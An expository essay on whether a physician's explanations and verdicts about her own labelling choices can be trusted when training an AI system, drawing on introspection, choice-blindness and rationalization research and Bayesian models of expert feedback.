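Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging what could plausibly have caused a response like theirs, not by remembering how they chose. They usually base these judgments on theories common in their culture. For example, a stocking's knit seems a more plausible reason for liking it than its place on the table.

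If that is right, a stranger with the same theories should be able to guess what a person will say. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file. They varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had influenced each judgement. Other people, who had not read the file, guessed how such facts would influence their own judgements. The table shows how closely the readers' reports correlated with the strangers' guesses and with the facts' real effects.

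| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and strangers' guesses | Readers' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Likability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Both the readers and the strangers correctly identified what had influenced the readers' judgement of the applicant's intelligence. On the other qualities, the readers were mostly wrong, and the strangers made similar mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of self-awareness that requires a person's report to be more accurate than an observer's.

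Nisbett and Wilson's theory would suggest that the physician wrote 60% for accuracy because doctors believe accuracy should come first. They suspect that even experts who state their weights fairly well are repeating what their teachers told them. Nisbett and Wilson suggest also asking an expert what weights a colleague uses. If that answer predicts the expert's own choices as well as her report about herself does, her report shows no special insight.

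On this account, the sceptic is right about any verdict that includes an explanation. If the physician says she picked B because she was tired, she is making a plausible guess that a colleague could also have made.

### Which reports to trust

These experiments have limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the subjects' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The studies also do not show that people can never report accurately. The correlations in the table are very imprecise because each compares only five facts.

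Group averages also don't reliably show that a particular person's explanation is wrong. If the word pairs raised the share of students giving the expected answers from 10% to 20%, about half of the students who gave those answers would have given them anyway. "My mother uses Tide" may have been the right explanation for some of them, and nobody can tell which.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, offered a theory of when to trust self-reports. While a person attends to something, it is in her short-term memory and she can put it into words. Other thoughts soon displace it, but some of it reaches long-term memory. She may later retrieve part of it, or mistakenly retrieve something similar. If a researcher asks about something she never attended to, she has nothing to retrieve and must infer an answer.

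So people report most reliably on what they were thinking about in a particular case, if they are asked during the task or immediately after it. Their reports are less trustworthy when someone asks for their reasons, for a general description of many cases, or for what they would have done in other circumstances. Nisbett and Wilson asked some questions of this kind, such as asking students who had read the shortened scene how the missing description would have affected them.

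Both papers discuss an experiment that Maier published in 1931. Subjects had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for someone holding one to reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When subjects were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some subjects had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that one instead. But Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described solving the problem in more than one step did report the hint. Those who didn't report it said the solution had come to them in a single step, so they may have had no intermediate thought to remember.

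Practice can have a similar effect. As a skill becomes automatic, its intermediate steps stop passing through short-term memory, and people can no longer report them. In her first week of labelling, the physician might notice herself thinking that one answer is more thorough, but by her three-thousandth pick she may see that B is better without noticing any thought that led her there.

Even a rule that someone writes down while using it can leave something out. Ericsson and Simon describe a 1974 concept-learning experiment in which people wrote down their rules and sorted a set of examples. A week later, they sorted the examples again from their written rules, and people who had never taken part sorted them from the same rules. All the sorts agreed fairly well, but the participants' second sorts were closer to the strangers' sorts than to their own first ones. The participants had apparently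 known something the week before that they hadn't written down.

By these standards, the physician's answer in March about why she picked B in January is unlikely to be trustworthy. To learn what she thinks about as she picks, the engineer should have her think aloud while she does it. Ericsson and Simon argue that thinking aloud may slow people down slightly but doesn't change how they do the task. Asking for explanations can change it, because people then pay attention to things they would otherwise have ignored.

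### People who knew their own weights

More recent evidence is more favorable to introspection. Morris and colleagues had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, using tables that listed nine attributes of each option. Afterwards, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute. The researchers compared each person's ratings with weights fitted to that person's choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films, with roughly 240 people in each study. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and their average guess was 0.44.

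About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. But excluding everyone who relied on just one attribute lowered the correlations only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

The choosers also estimated their own weights more accurately than observers did. The observers were other participants who saw all of one person's choices and could earn a bonus for working out the weights behind them. Their estimates correlated with the fitted weights at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. Observers who were demographically similar to the chooser did no better than the rest, which is some evidence that choosers were not just applying theories common among people like them.

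Morris and colleagues attribute the older pessimism about self-insight partly to the methods used. Earlier studies assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds up the results, but only 40% of these participants did. Most used shortcuts, such as going by one attribute or giving several attributes equal weight. Simulations also showed that measuring one person's weights required a large number of choices, which may explain why Farber, using far fewer, found so little self-insight.

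The setting probably matters at least as much. The people choosing homes saw the attributes named in a table and were told at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Someone who keeps looking for the biggest home will know she is doing it, while a shopper who prefers the stockings on the right has no such thought to remember.

So both sets of results could be correct. Nisbett and Wilson expect accurate reports when the real influences are noticeable and plausible. They also say a person may do better than observers because she knows what she was attending to or trying to do. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most likely explanation for the choosers' advantage, but they acknowledge they haven't proved it.

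The physician deliberately looks for accuracy, so it is like the size of a home. Length is more like the position of the stockings, because the answers don't come with word counts and she would be embarrassed to learn that length affected her. *Self-Knowledge*, a review of why people understand themselves poorly, distinguishes motives for not knowing something from mental processes that people can't observe. Both could keep her from noticing the effect of length.

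Averages don't show whether any particular expert is a good reporter. The people choosing homes and films ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the questionnaires about introspection strongly or consistently predicted who would do well. So the engineer can't learn much by asking the physician how well she knows herself. Her confidence may not help either. *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* (2021) states its finding in its title, and choices between close pairs such as G and H may well be weakly supported in this way.

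### What she wants and what moved her

The sceptic treats every verdict as a report about the physician. But "the patient should get A" is what Moran calls an avowal, and she can make it without knowing why she once picked B. For all their pessimism, Nisbett and Wilson say that people know their own evaluations and plans better than observers do. They mainly deny that people can observe the process that produced them. (Even evaluations can escape notice, though. They cite an experiment in which people went closer to a boa constrictor after a misleading recording of their heartbeats, but did not report being less afraid.)

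None of this shows what the physician wanted in January. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinions and changed their minds. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, the students gave their new opinions. Students in a control group remembered their old opinions accurately. The physician could likewise change her mind in March and sincerely say that she had always preferred A. The engineer therefore can't use the physician's recollection to decide whether the confrontation revealed an old intent or replaced it.

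If the verdict is a judgement about the answers, however, it is the same sort of judgement as the January pick, and whatever distorted the pick may also distort the verdict. A shopper who reconsidered the stockings might well choose the pair on the right again. So the sceptic should worry less about the physician's insight into herself than about her judgement of medical answers.

The engineer can test that judgement by swapping the positions of A and B. He can also have a colleague pad A and trim B without changing their medical content, much as *JudgmentBench* reversed the lengths of some legal documents. If her verdict then switches to the longer answer, length still biases her.

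It is also easier for a physician to judge a case she is shown than to describe her policy, because she only has to read two answers rather than summarize hundreds of choices, most of which she has forgotten. Reilly and Doherty's students could recognize policies they had stated badly, so a physician who describes her policy badly may still judge a case well.

But an easier question also gives the engineer less information. Suppose the physician decides that the patient should get B after all. The engineer still doesn't know whether the system should reward length or completeness, because B has both. He might ask, "Did length sway you, or did you take it as a sign of completeness?" Like the stocking shoppers, she would then have to know what caused her choice, and completeness is a far more respectable explanation than length.

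| Question for the physician | What she must know to answer it | How to check without relying on her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer should this patient get? | What the answers contain and what she wants for patients | Have her judge the pair again with the positions swapped |
| Should a longer answer win if it adds nothing? | What she wants | Have her judge pairs of that kind |
| Did length sway you when you picked B? | What caused a past choice | Vary length alone in new pairs |
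| Did you take length as a sign of completeness? | What caused the choice, and how | Vary length alone, with and without a list of what each answer covers |
| Will you give length 10% from now on? | How she will behave | Fit a model to her later picks |

To test for completeness, he might gather 200 pairs of answers in which both cover the same points but one is longer. For a random half of the pairs, he adds a checklist showing what each answer covers. Suppose she picks the longer answer 75% of the time without the checklist and 52% of the time with it. Length then seems to have mattered mainly as a sign of completeness, since it lost most of its effect once she could see what each answer covered. If she still picks the longer answer 74% of the time with the checklist, she must like longer answers for some other reason.

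The test shows how she picks now, and it is evidence of how she picked in January only if she still works in much the same way. For a future system, the engineer may not need to know what caused her choices. He can show her a short, complete answer beside a long, incomplete one and ask which the patient should get. He needs the causal explanation mainly to decide what to do with the thousands of labels she has already given him.

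### How to test a verdict

One test is to ask for the verdict twice. Suppose the physician sides with either her rule or her pick on each of 40 conflicts. A month later she sees them again without her earlier answers and gives the same verdict on 34, or 85%. Some of that agreement could be chance. If she sides with her rule 80% of the time on both occasions, unrelated verdicts would agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, measures how far her agreement is from chance towards perfect. Here it is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53, so her verdicts are much less stable than 85% suggests.

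The engineer should also vary the wording, because asking "Do you want to correct this pick?" implies that the pick is wrong, while asking "Do you want to correct your rule?" implies that the rule is. He can choose at random which question to ask about each conflict. If the expert sides with her rule far more often when he asks about correcting the pick, his wording is causing some of her verdicts.

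Wording also matters when the engineer asks the physician for her reasons. Ericsson and Simon argue that a detail someone volunteers is better evidence than a "yes" to a question that suggests it. The physician probably noticed that A omits the warning signs if she mentions it unprompted, but she may be guessing if she only agrees when the engineer asks whether the omission mattered.

A verdict that changes with the month or the wording is a poor guide, but a stable verdict can still be wrong. In the job applicant study, readers and strangers agreed closely about what makes an applicant likable, although the readers' reports had no positive correlation with what had influenced them. They probably agreed because they shared a theory. In the same way, one person's theory could keep her reports consistent from month to month. Or the physician might settle every conflict by looking up her written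 weights. She would then give the same verdicts every time, but the engineer would learn nothing from them that he couldn't have worked out from the rule.

Her choices on new pairs are a harder test. Suppose her verdicts support giving length 20% of the weight. The engineer finds 50 new pairs on which this revised rule and her captured policy favour different answers, because pairs on which they agree can't distinguish them. Some weeks later, she judges the pairs a few at a time, reading both answers in full and without seeing any weights. If she follows the revised rule on 40 of the 50, it has predicted 80% of her choices, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. In that case, her verdicts contained information about how she chooses when she takes care. If she follows it on only 25, it has predicted her choices no better than a coin toss would.

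This test is imperfect because length may bias her careful choices too, and she may remember the confrontation and try to live up to her verdicts. Her careful choices are still the closest thing he has to a standard for claims about what she wants the system to do. They are a poor standard for a claim that length didn't sway her in January, when she may have been hurrying. To test that claim, he would have to vary length while she worked under similar pressure. Both tests would check the claims against what she does with new answers instead of asking her for another account of herself, so he can stop the sceptic's regress there.

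## Whether confrontation makes experts rationalize

Testing the physician on new answers works only if the confrontation hasn't already changed how she judges them. Suppose that in March, when the engineer shows her A and B beside her weights, she still chooses B and gives a reason she has never given before: "Long answers are safer for patients." A critic of confrontation could make two objections, which need different evidence.

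One objection is that she invented the reason afterward, and that in January she picked B because it looked thorough, without thinking about safety. If so, and the engineer believes her, he will misread many old labels as judgements about safety.

The other objection is that the reason the expert invented then changes what she wants, so confronting her alters the intent the engineer was trying to discover. After telling the engineer that long answers are safer, she comes to believe it. In April she picks the longer of two answers about hay fever, although the extra length is padding and she would have picked the shorter one in January.

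An expert might invent a reason for her choice, forget it by evening and go on picking as before. Her view can also change without her inventing anything, as when a colleague persuades her that length matters and she remembers the conversation well. She can also rationalize in favour of her stated rule. If she excuses a choice that broke the rule by saying "I was tired", that may be just as invented as defending the choice with "long answers are safer". An engineer who trusts written rules will find the excuse easier to believe.

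### Reasons for choices people never made

Nisbett and Wilson's group results could not show which people had invented their reasons. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify them. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women each and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

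People objected on the spot in only 13% of the 354 swaps. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something brought the figure to at most 26%. People noticed no more swaps when the two faces looked less alike, but they noticed more when they had unlimited time to choose. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

Some of the explanations can't have been true. A person who had chosen a blonde woman might say they chose her for her dark hair, which only the substituted face had. Other people gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn. Many reasons were general enough to fit either face. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as those of real ones, so the engineer probably can't recognize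 an invented reason by how it sounds.

Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading, that people invent their reasons for ordinary choices too. The experiment doesn't establish that. Someone who receives the wrong face has no true reason for choosing it, but her explanation could sound the same as that of someone who receives the right face and remembers her reason.

### Annotators who rate a language model's answers

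The experiment closest to the physician's work is in Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026). Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of answers from a language model. For four of the pairs, the next page showed only the answer the worker had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked them to justify the selection. The workers objected to 9% of the 200 swaps.

In one case, a worker chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said Lucifer was itself a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

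The 91% of swaps that went unreported is a poor measure of how often workers invented reasons. Wu had language models sort the justifications by which answer they described, then checked the results. Only 21% of the justifications drew on the substituted answer. Another 34.5% drew on the answer the worker had chosen, and those workers may have hardly looked at the page. A further 35.5% were too vague to tell ("Good response. I like it").

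The workers may also not have cared much about which answer they chose. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels 56% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Someone with no preference has little reason to object when the page shows the other answer.

Wu notes that professional annotators may behave differently. A physician would surely notice if the answer she had supposedly chosen sent a patient with chest pain home, but she might not notice a swap between close answers such as G and H. There is little direct evidence either way. The Choice Blindness Lab's *Publications*, which lists work from Johansson and Hall's group up to 2022, has titles about voters, consumers and people with obsessive-compulsive symptoms, but none about professionals judging cases in their own field.

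The physician's confrontation also differs from both experiments in two ways. The engineer shows her both answers in full, which ought to protect her, but he does so two months and several thousand picks later. If he told her that she had picked A in January, she might accept it simply because she had forgotten, which wouldn't show whether she knew her own mind at the time. It matters more whether she defends the pick after rereading the answers.

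### When people adopt the false choice

When people rate an item higher after choosing it, the choice may not have made them like it more. Psychologists long believed that it did. In the standard experiment, people rated some items, chose between two they had rated about equally, and then rated everything again. The chosen item's rating rose and the rejected item's fell. But Chen and Risen found in 2010 that the same thing happened when people gave both ratings before they chose, so the choice could not have caused the change. Any single rating is a noisy measure of preference, and the choice gave more information about which item people had preferred all along.

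The engineer faces the same problem. If the physician sides with B in March and rates long answers more highly in April, her verdict may have changed her preferences or revealed one she already had. To tell which, someone else has to control which answer she believes she chose.

The card trick changed people's later choices in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013). Forty people chose between pairs of faces, and three times each the experimenter swapped the photograph they had chosen for the one they had rejected. A little later, they chose again from the same pairs. People repeated their first choice 93.3% of the time when they had been handed the right photograph, but 56.6% of the time after a swap. After swaps they never noticed, the figure was 43.8%, so they now chose the face they had originally rejected more often than not. Both faces were in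 front of them when they chose again, so showing the physician both A and B may protect her less than one would hope.

People had also spent longer looking at the face they were wrongly given, and familiarity alone can make a face more attractive. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 40 more people. Half went through the card trick, this time without rating the faces. The other half spent ten seconds holding a picture of either the face they had chosen or the one they had rejected, with no deception.

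| | Repeated the first choice after holding the chosen face | Repeated it after holding the rejected face |
|---|---|---|
| Card trick | 83.3% | 61.6% |
| Open viewing | 88.3% | 78.3% |

Exposure may explain some of the shift, though probably not all of it. Johansson and colleagues conclude that it can't explain the shift, but consistency fell by about 22 points in the first group and 10 in the second, and with only 60 choices behind each percentage, chance could easily have produced the difference between those falls.

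Neither experiment shows whether people changed because they believed they had chosen the face or because they had also explained why. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) separated these two possible causes in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. They asked 140 people in Sweden how far they agreed with 12 political proposals, such as returning control of schools from local councils to the state. The survey software then moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale. An experimenter went over these two answers and two unaltered ones with the participant. A random half of the participants only had to confirm each answer, and the rest also had to explain it.

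Participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. When they rated the proposals again, a few minutes later and then about a week later, their opinions had shifted towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who had given explanations. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results. In that experiment, people with better analytical skills corrected more of the alterations, but people more involved in politics did not.

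This is the strongest evidence for the second charge, because the researchers decided at random who had to explain. Explaining also makes people spend longer on the false answer, though, so the reasons themselves may not account for the whole effect. An engineer who asks "Why did you pick B?" may strengthen the preference he is trying to measure. He has one advantage over the experimenters, because the physician really did pick B. But if she picked it by mistake, explaining the choice could make her prefer it.

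How long such changes last seems to depend on what people are choosing between. Strandberg and colleagues report that in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya and colleagues, 2014), choices between faces shifted at first, but the shift had gone a week later. Johansson and colleagues describe another experiment, in which people believed they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed too briefly to see, but the screen had shown only nonsense symbols. The participants came to like the places they thought they had chosen, and some of this preference remained up to three years later.

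Researchers disagree about why this happens. Johansson and colleagues think people infer what they like from what they believe they chose. *The right face at the wrong place* suggests several other explanations, including that people repeat choices they think they made because they want to be consistent. If the desire for consistency is the reason, the physician might repeat her March verdict in April without liking long answers any more than before.

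### Philosophers and their principles

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave moral problems to professional philosophers, which tested experts on their own subject, unlike the studies that used photographs and political surveys. One principle they studied was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. Someone who accepts it might allow a bystander to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but not to push a man into its path to stop it.

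Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, varied the order in which people read such cases. The order affected philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. It also substantially influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

One explanation is that the order of the cases influenced some philosophers' judgements, and they then chose a principle to justify those judgements. But reflective equilibrium requires adjusting principles to fit judgements, as well as judgements to fit principles. The philosophers may have reasoned properly from cases to principle, and the order may have affected their principle because it had already affected their judgements.

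The physician could do the same. If the engineer starts with chest pain, where the longer answer lists the warning signs, she may write that long answers are safer. If he starts with hay fever, where the longer answer is padded, she may write that patients stop reading long answers. She would be sincere both times and might then apply whichever rule she had written to every case that followed.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case or other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effects of order or wording on the philosophers' judgments. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue, or who claimed expertise on it. So if the physician says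 she has always thought that long answers are safer, the engineer should not assume that the order in which he showed her the pairs did not influence her.

A medical expert may not be equally easy to sway on every pair. Philosophers study the cases they do because those cases are hard, while many medical pairs are easy.

### Criteria that follow the favourite

Experts can also change a criterion to suit a choice they have already made. In Uhlmann and Cohen's *Constructed Criteria* (2005), people evaluated applicants for police chief. Some applicants were streetwise but had little formal education, and others were well educated but not streetwise. The researchers also varied the applicant's gender. People rated education as more important to the job when a male applicant had it than when he lacked it. They could favour the man by changing what the job required, without misjudging the applicants.

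In a further experiment, people who committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex did not discriminate. Holding the physician to the rule she wrote before seeing any answers might similarly prevent rationalization, but if the answers showed that she had left out something important, she couldn't add it. The hiring commitment didn't have this drawback because the applicant's sex was irrelevant to the job.

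If the expert is bending her criterion to fit the answer she favours, she should say that thoroughness matters when that answer is long and that brevity matters when it is short, even in otherwise similar cases. If she has learned something about warning signs, she should demand them from short and long answers alike.

Giving reasons can also make a judgement worse. In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam had an average correlation of 0.11 with trained tasters' rankings, compared with 0.55 for students who just tasted and rated. In a second study, students who analysed their reasons made college course choices that matched expert opinion less closely. Wilson and Schooler argue that people focus on whatever reasons come easily to mind and then adjust their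 preferences to fit.

The physician is less exposed to this than the students, because she has the vocabulary to explain what makes a medical answer good, while most people can't say much about jam. But she too may favour whatever is easiest to put into words.

### Whether consistency is an improvement

These experiments suggest that people will often change their rules and choices until the two match, but that doesn't mean the result represents them better. Linares (2009) tested whether it does in *Are inconsistent decisions better?*. According to *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*, 18 graduate students ranked cars using the *analytic hierarchy process*, in which people compare items two at a time and say how many times more important or preferable one is than the other.

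Such comparisons often conflict. Suppose the physician says that accuracy matters twice as much as clarity, clarity 1.5 times as much as length, and accuracy six times as much as length. Her first two answers imply that accuracy matters only three times as much as length. One repair spreads the discrepancy evenly across all three answers, changing them to about 2.5, 1.9 and 4.8. These figures are consistent, since 2.5 × 1.9 is about 4.8, but she gave none of them.

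In Linares's experiment, an algorithm removed the inconsistencies and produced a new ranking of the cars. Most of the students said the new ranking did not represent their preferences any better. Linares takes this as a reason to tolerate some inconsistency in people's decisions.

Linares's result is only suggestive because the study had just 18 students. It also concerns repairs that a computer made for people, whereas a confrontation lets the physician decide what to change. The students in Benjamin and colleagues' study of retirement investments resolved many of their inconsistencies when they could choose how. Still, Linares's finding is a good reason not to measure success by the number of conflicts that disappear. An engineer could remove all 600 of the physician's conflicts by overwriting her picks with her rule.

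### The case for rationalizing

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that rationalization is useful on the whole. Besides reasons, people act on habits, instincts and social norms, which often contain good information that nobody has put into words. For example, an infant who crawls to the edge of a drop pulls back by instinct, not because she believes heights are dangerous. If she then explains her behaviour by supposing that she did believe this, and adopts the belief, she has learned something true from a false explanation.

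On this view, "Long answers are safer for patients" may be a false explanation of why the physician picked B in January and still be a good thing for her to believe in March. Perhaps over twenty years she saw patients harmed after hurried explanations and grew uneasy with short ones, without ever forming a rule. When she explains her pick, she turns that unease into a statement that the engineer can use and a researcher can test.

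Cushman's argument depends on where the behaviour came from. He grants that if people acted only on sound reasoning or plain error, rationalizing would just spread the errors into their beliefs. Rationalizing is useful, he argues, because instincts, habits and norms usually serve some purpose. The physician's habits from the clinic probably do, because she could see whether her patients got better. But when she labels answers, nobody tells her which of the ones she picked went on to help a patient. If she has learned to favour long answers, nothing has corrected that bias, and rationalizing it would only give her a medical justification for it.

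Cushman also claims only that rationalization helps on average, and he offers little direct evidence that people who rationalize more make better plans afterward. In *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, Stafford questions how well psychologists have established the phenomenon, and Chen and Risen's result shows that at least one classic demonstration of it was flawed.

A simpler defence of the physician is that she may have revised her criterion because the cases taught her something, as the developers who tested EvalGen did when they saw outputs they hadn't imagined. In that case she isn't rationalizing, provided she says "I now think long answers are safer" and doesn't claim to have thought so in January. An engineer who hears only the new criterion can't tell whether she learned something from the cases or is rationalizing.

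### Checks that separate correction from rationalization

The engineer can build checks into the confrontation. None of them is decisive, and each costs him something.

| Check | Sign of correction | Sign of rationalization | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham conflicts | She defends her real picks much more often than planted ones | She defends both about equally often | Deception, and pairs he can't use for training |
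| Random order of rule and cases | She gives similar verdicts in either order | Her verdicts depend on what she saw first | More conflicts, and preferably several curators |
| Neutral wording | She gives similar verdicts whichever way he asks | Her verdicts follow the question | Fewer explanations to learn from |
| An option to leave the conflict standing | She uses it on pairs she finds close | Without it, she gives confident reasons on such pairs and later reverses them | Fewer verdicts |
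| A delay | She reaches the same verdict again without seeing the first | Her verdict and reason change | Weeks of waiting |
| Predictions on unseen cases | Her reason fits picks she made before the confrontation as well as later ones | It fits only the later picks | A colleague's time to score the cases |

To stage a sham conflict, the engineer chooses a pair of answers on which the physician followed her rule. Suppose she picked the shorter, more accurate answer. The engineer tells her that she picked the longer one, shows her both answers and her weights, and asks what the system should learn. She may say that the record is wrong, side with her rule, or defend a pick she never made.

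Suppose she defends her pick in 24 of 40 real conflicts (60%). If she defends only 2 of 20 planted picks (10%), her verdicts depend on something in the answers or in her own judgement, not only on what he tells her she did. If she defends 11 of the 20 (55%), he has no evidence of that. He hasn't disproved it either, because with so few conflicts, her true rate of defending real picks could be anywhere from about 22 points lower to 32 points higher than her rate for planted ones. He should also choose sham pairs that aren't close, because she might reasonably defend either answer in a close pair.

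If false choices can shift later preferences, an engineer who uses sham conflicts to test whether he is changing the physician's intent may change it by doing so. The researchers in both the 2013 and the 2018 experiments revealed the trick only after their last measurement, so their results don't show whether learning the truth undoes the shift. The engineer should plant false picks only on pairs he won't use for training, and tell her afterwards which picks were false. He also can't plant many, because once she catches one she will suspect the rest. For this reason, Johansson and colleagues reanalysed their 2005 data without the choices each person made after first detecting a false one.

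He could avoid most of the deception by warning the physician that some of the records contain deliberate errors. She would then be more alert than usual, and people report more mismatches when the experimenter seems unreliable. The test might therefore overstate how well she normally resists false records. But because being alert makes her less likely to accept a false record, he might give the warning in real confrontations too.

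The engineer can vary the order by showing her the rule first in half of the conflicts. In the other half, she reads both answers and says which the patient should get before he shows her the rule or her old pick. After the first few conflicts she will remember her rule, so he would learn more by giving different orders to different curators. If the order changes their verdicts, he knows that some of them depend on the presentation, but not which order shows what the curators want.

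He might ask, "Your record shows B and your rule favours A. What, if anything, should the system learn from this pair?" This wording doesn't imply that either the record or the rule is mistaken, and it doesn't ask for a reason. Strandberg and colleagues' results suggest getting each verdict first, then asking for her reasons on a random half of the conflicts. Some weeks later, he can compare new pairs that resemble each half. If she has moved further towards her verdicts on pairs like those she explained than on pairs like the others, explaining has changed her. The drawback is that he loses half of her explanations, including some that would have shown him which cue he had forgotten.

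He can also test the option to leave a conflict standing by removing it from a random half of the conflicts. She then has to give a verdict on every pair in that half, even when she has no view. If those verdicts turn out much less stable a month later than the verdicts from the other half, he was forcing her to make up answers. If they are just as stable, she may have been using the option to save effort.

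Asking the physician again after a delay is the easiest check to misread. If the physician abandons a verdict after a week, it was probably never reliable. But a verdict that lasts a week may still be a rationalization, because Strandberg and colleagues' participants still held some of their planted opinions after that long. A short pause for reflection during the session can't replace the delay, since it didn't help the philosophers.

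The engineer can still test the physician's reason against picks she has already made. If she was choosing long answers for safety in January, she should have favoured them more when the patient might have been in danger. The engineer can take 200 pairs from January in which the answers were equally accurate but one was longer, and ask a colleague to mark which concern urgent symptoms. Suppose half do. If the physician took the longer answer in 80 of the 100 urgent pairs and 52 of the 100 routine ones, her reason fits the picks she made before anyone asked her about them, but it doesn't if the figures are 70 and 68.

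A good fit would not prove that she chose answers for safety, because urgent answers may differ in other ways that influenced her, such as listing more warning signs. But she can't change her January picks to match what she said in March, whereas in any test on new answers she could choose picks that match.

He can then run the same comparison on pairs she judges in April. If the figures were 70 and 68 in January and are 80 and 52 in April, she has started to act on a reason that her earlier picks did not reflect. To attribute the change to the confrontation, he would also need to compare her with curators he never confronted, in case they changed the same way over the spring. She may still be right about the medicine, but to find out, a researcher would have to give long and short answers to patients with urgent symptoms and see which group sought help in time.

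## How a learning system should weigh the expert's verdict

Even after these checks, the engineer will only partly trust some verdicts, and he still has to train the system. The physician's rule gives length a weight of 10%, her picks imply 45%, and in March she says she should have picked A. He could treat her verdict as final and train the system on A as the right answer. He could count the verdict as further evidence of her intent, alongside the rule and the picks. Or he could have the system stay uncertain between the rule and the picks, and act cautiously wherever they lead to different answers.

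### What one verdict is worth

To treat the verdict as evidence, the engineer needs to know how likely she was to give it. Suppose he starts at even odds between two hypotheses, that her rule is her intent and that her choices are. He thinks she would side with the rule 80% of the time if the rule is her intent, and 40% of the time if it isn't. She sides with the rule, so by Bayes' theorem:

probability that the rule is her intent = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 67%

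If she had sided with her pick, the probability would have fallen to (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 25%. That verdict would have changed his estimate more, because it is three times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, while the verdict she gave is only twice as likely.

Now suppose she would side with the rule 80% of the time whether or not it reflects her intent, perhaps because she dislikes disowning something she wrote. The two rates cancel, so her verdict leaves his estimate at 50%, however firmly she gives it.

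Obeying her amounts to setting the rates at 100% and 0%. That may be reasonable for A and B alone, since she is entitled to decide which answer the patient gets. It is much riskier to change the weights on thousands of other pairs as though she could not have been wrong.

Both hypotheses also assume that she had an intent in January. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that someone facing a hard choice may have no preference for her behaviour to reveal, so a system can't reliably learn her values from her choice of Lisbon over Barcelona. The engineer can add this possibility to the calculation. Suppose he gives the rule 40%, the choices 40% and "undecided" 20%, and thinks an undecided physician would side with the rule 60% of the time. Her verdict for the rule raises its probability to 53% and lowers that of the choices to 27%, but leaves "undecided" at 20%.

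### Verdicts as noisy choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general formula for such rates. They treat any feedback as a choice among options, which the person makes more or less rationally. Someone who switches a robot off, for example, could have let it carry on, so she presumably preferred it to stop. The formula is:

probability of choosing an option = e^(β × value of that option) / sum of e^(β × value) over all the options

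The number β measures how reliably the expert picks the better option, and at zero she picks at random. The engineer also has to say what each option would make the system do, which Jeon and colleagues call *grounding*.

Suppose that siding with the rule makes the system send A, and siding with the pick makes it send B. If the rule is her intent, A is worth 8.0 and B 6.3, and with β at 0.82 the formula gives an 80% chance that she sides with the rule. If her choices are her intent, A is worth 5.65 and B 7.35. B now leads by the same 1.7, so the formula gives a 20% chance that she sides with the rule, not 40%. Her siding with the rule would then raise the probability that the rule is her intent to 80% instead of 67%. The formula overstates the evidence because it has no term for her reluctance to disown the rule. The engineer could add one, but he would have to get its size from another source.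 Jeon and colleagues themselves warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse goal than a designer could have written by hand.

Their approach shows why the options on the screen matter. An edit to the physician's rule is stronger evidence of her intent if she could have changed her pick instead. By the same reasoning, they would treat the rule itself as evidence of what she wants in the kinds of cases she had in mind. If she was thinking of 200-word answers when she gave length a 10% weight, the engineer learns little from that weight about what she wants in 2,000-word answers.

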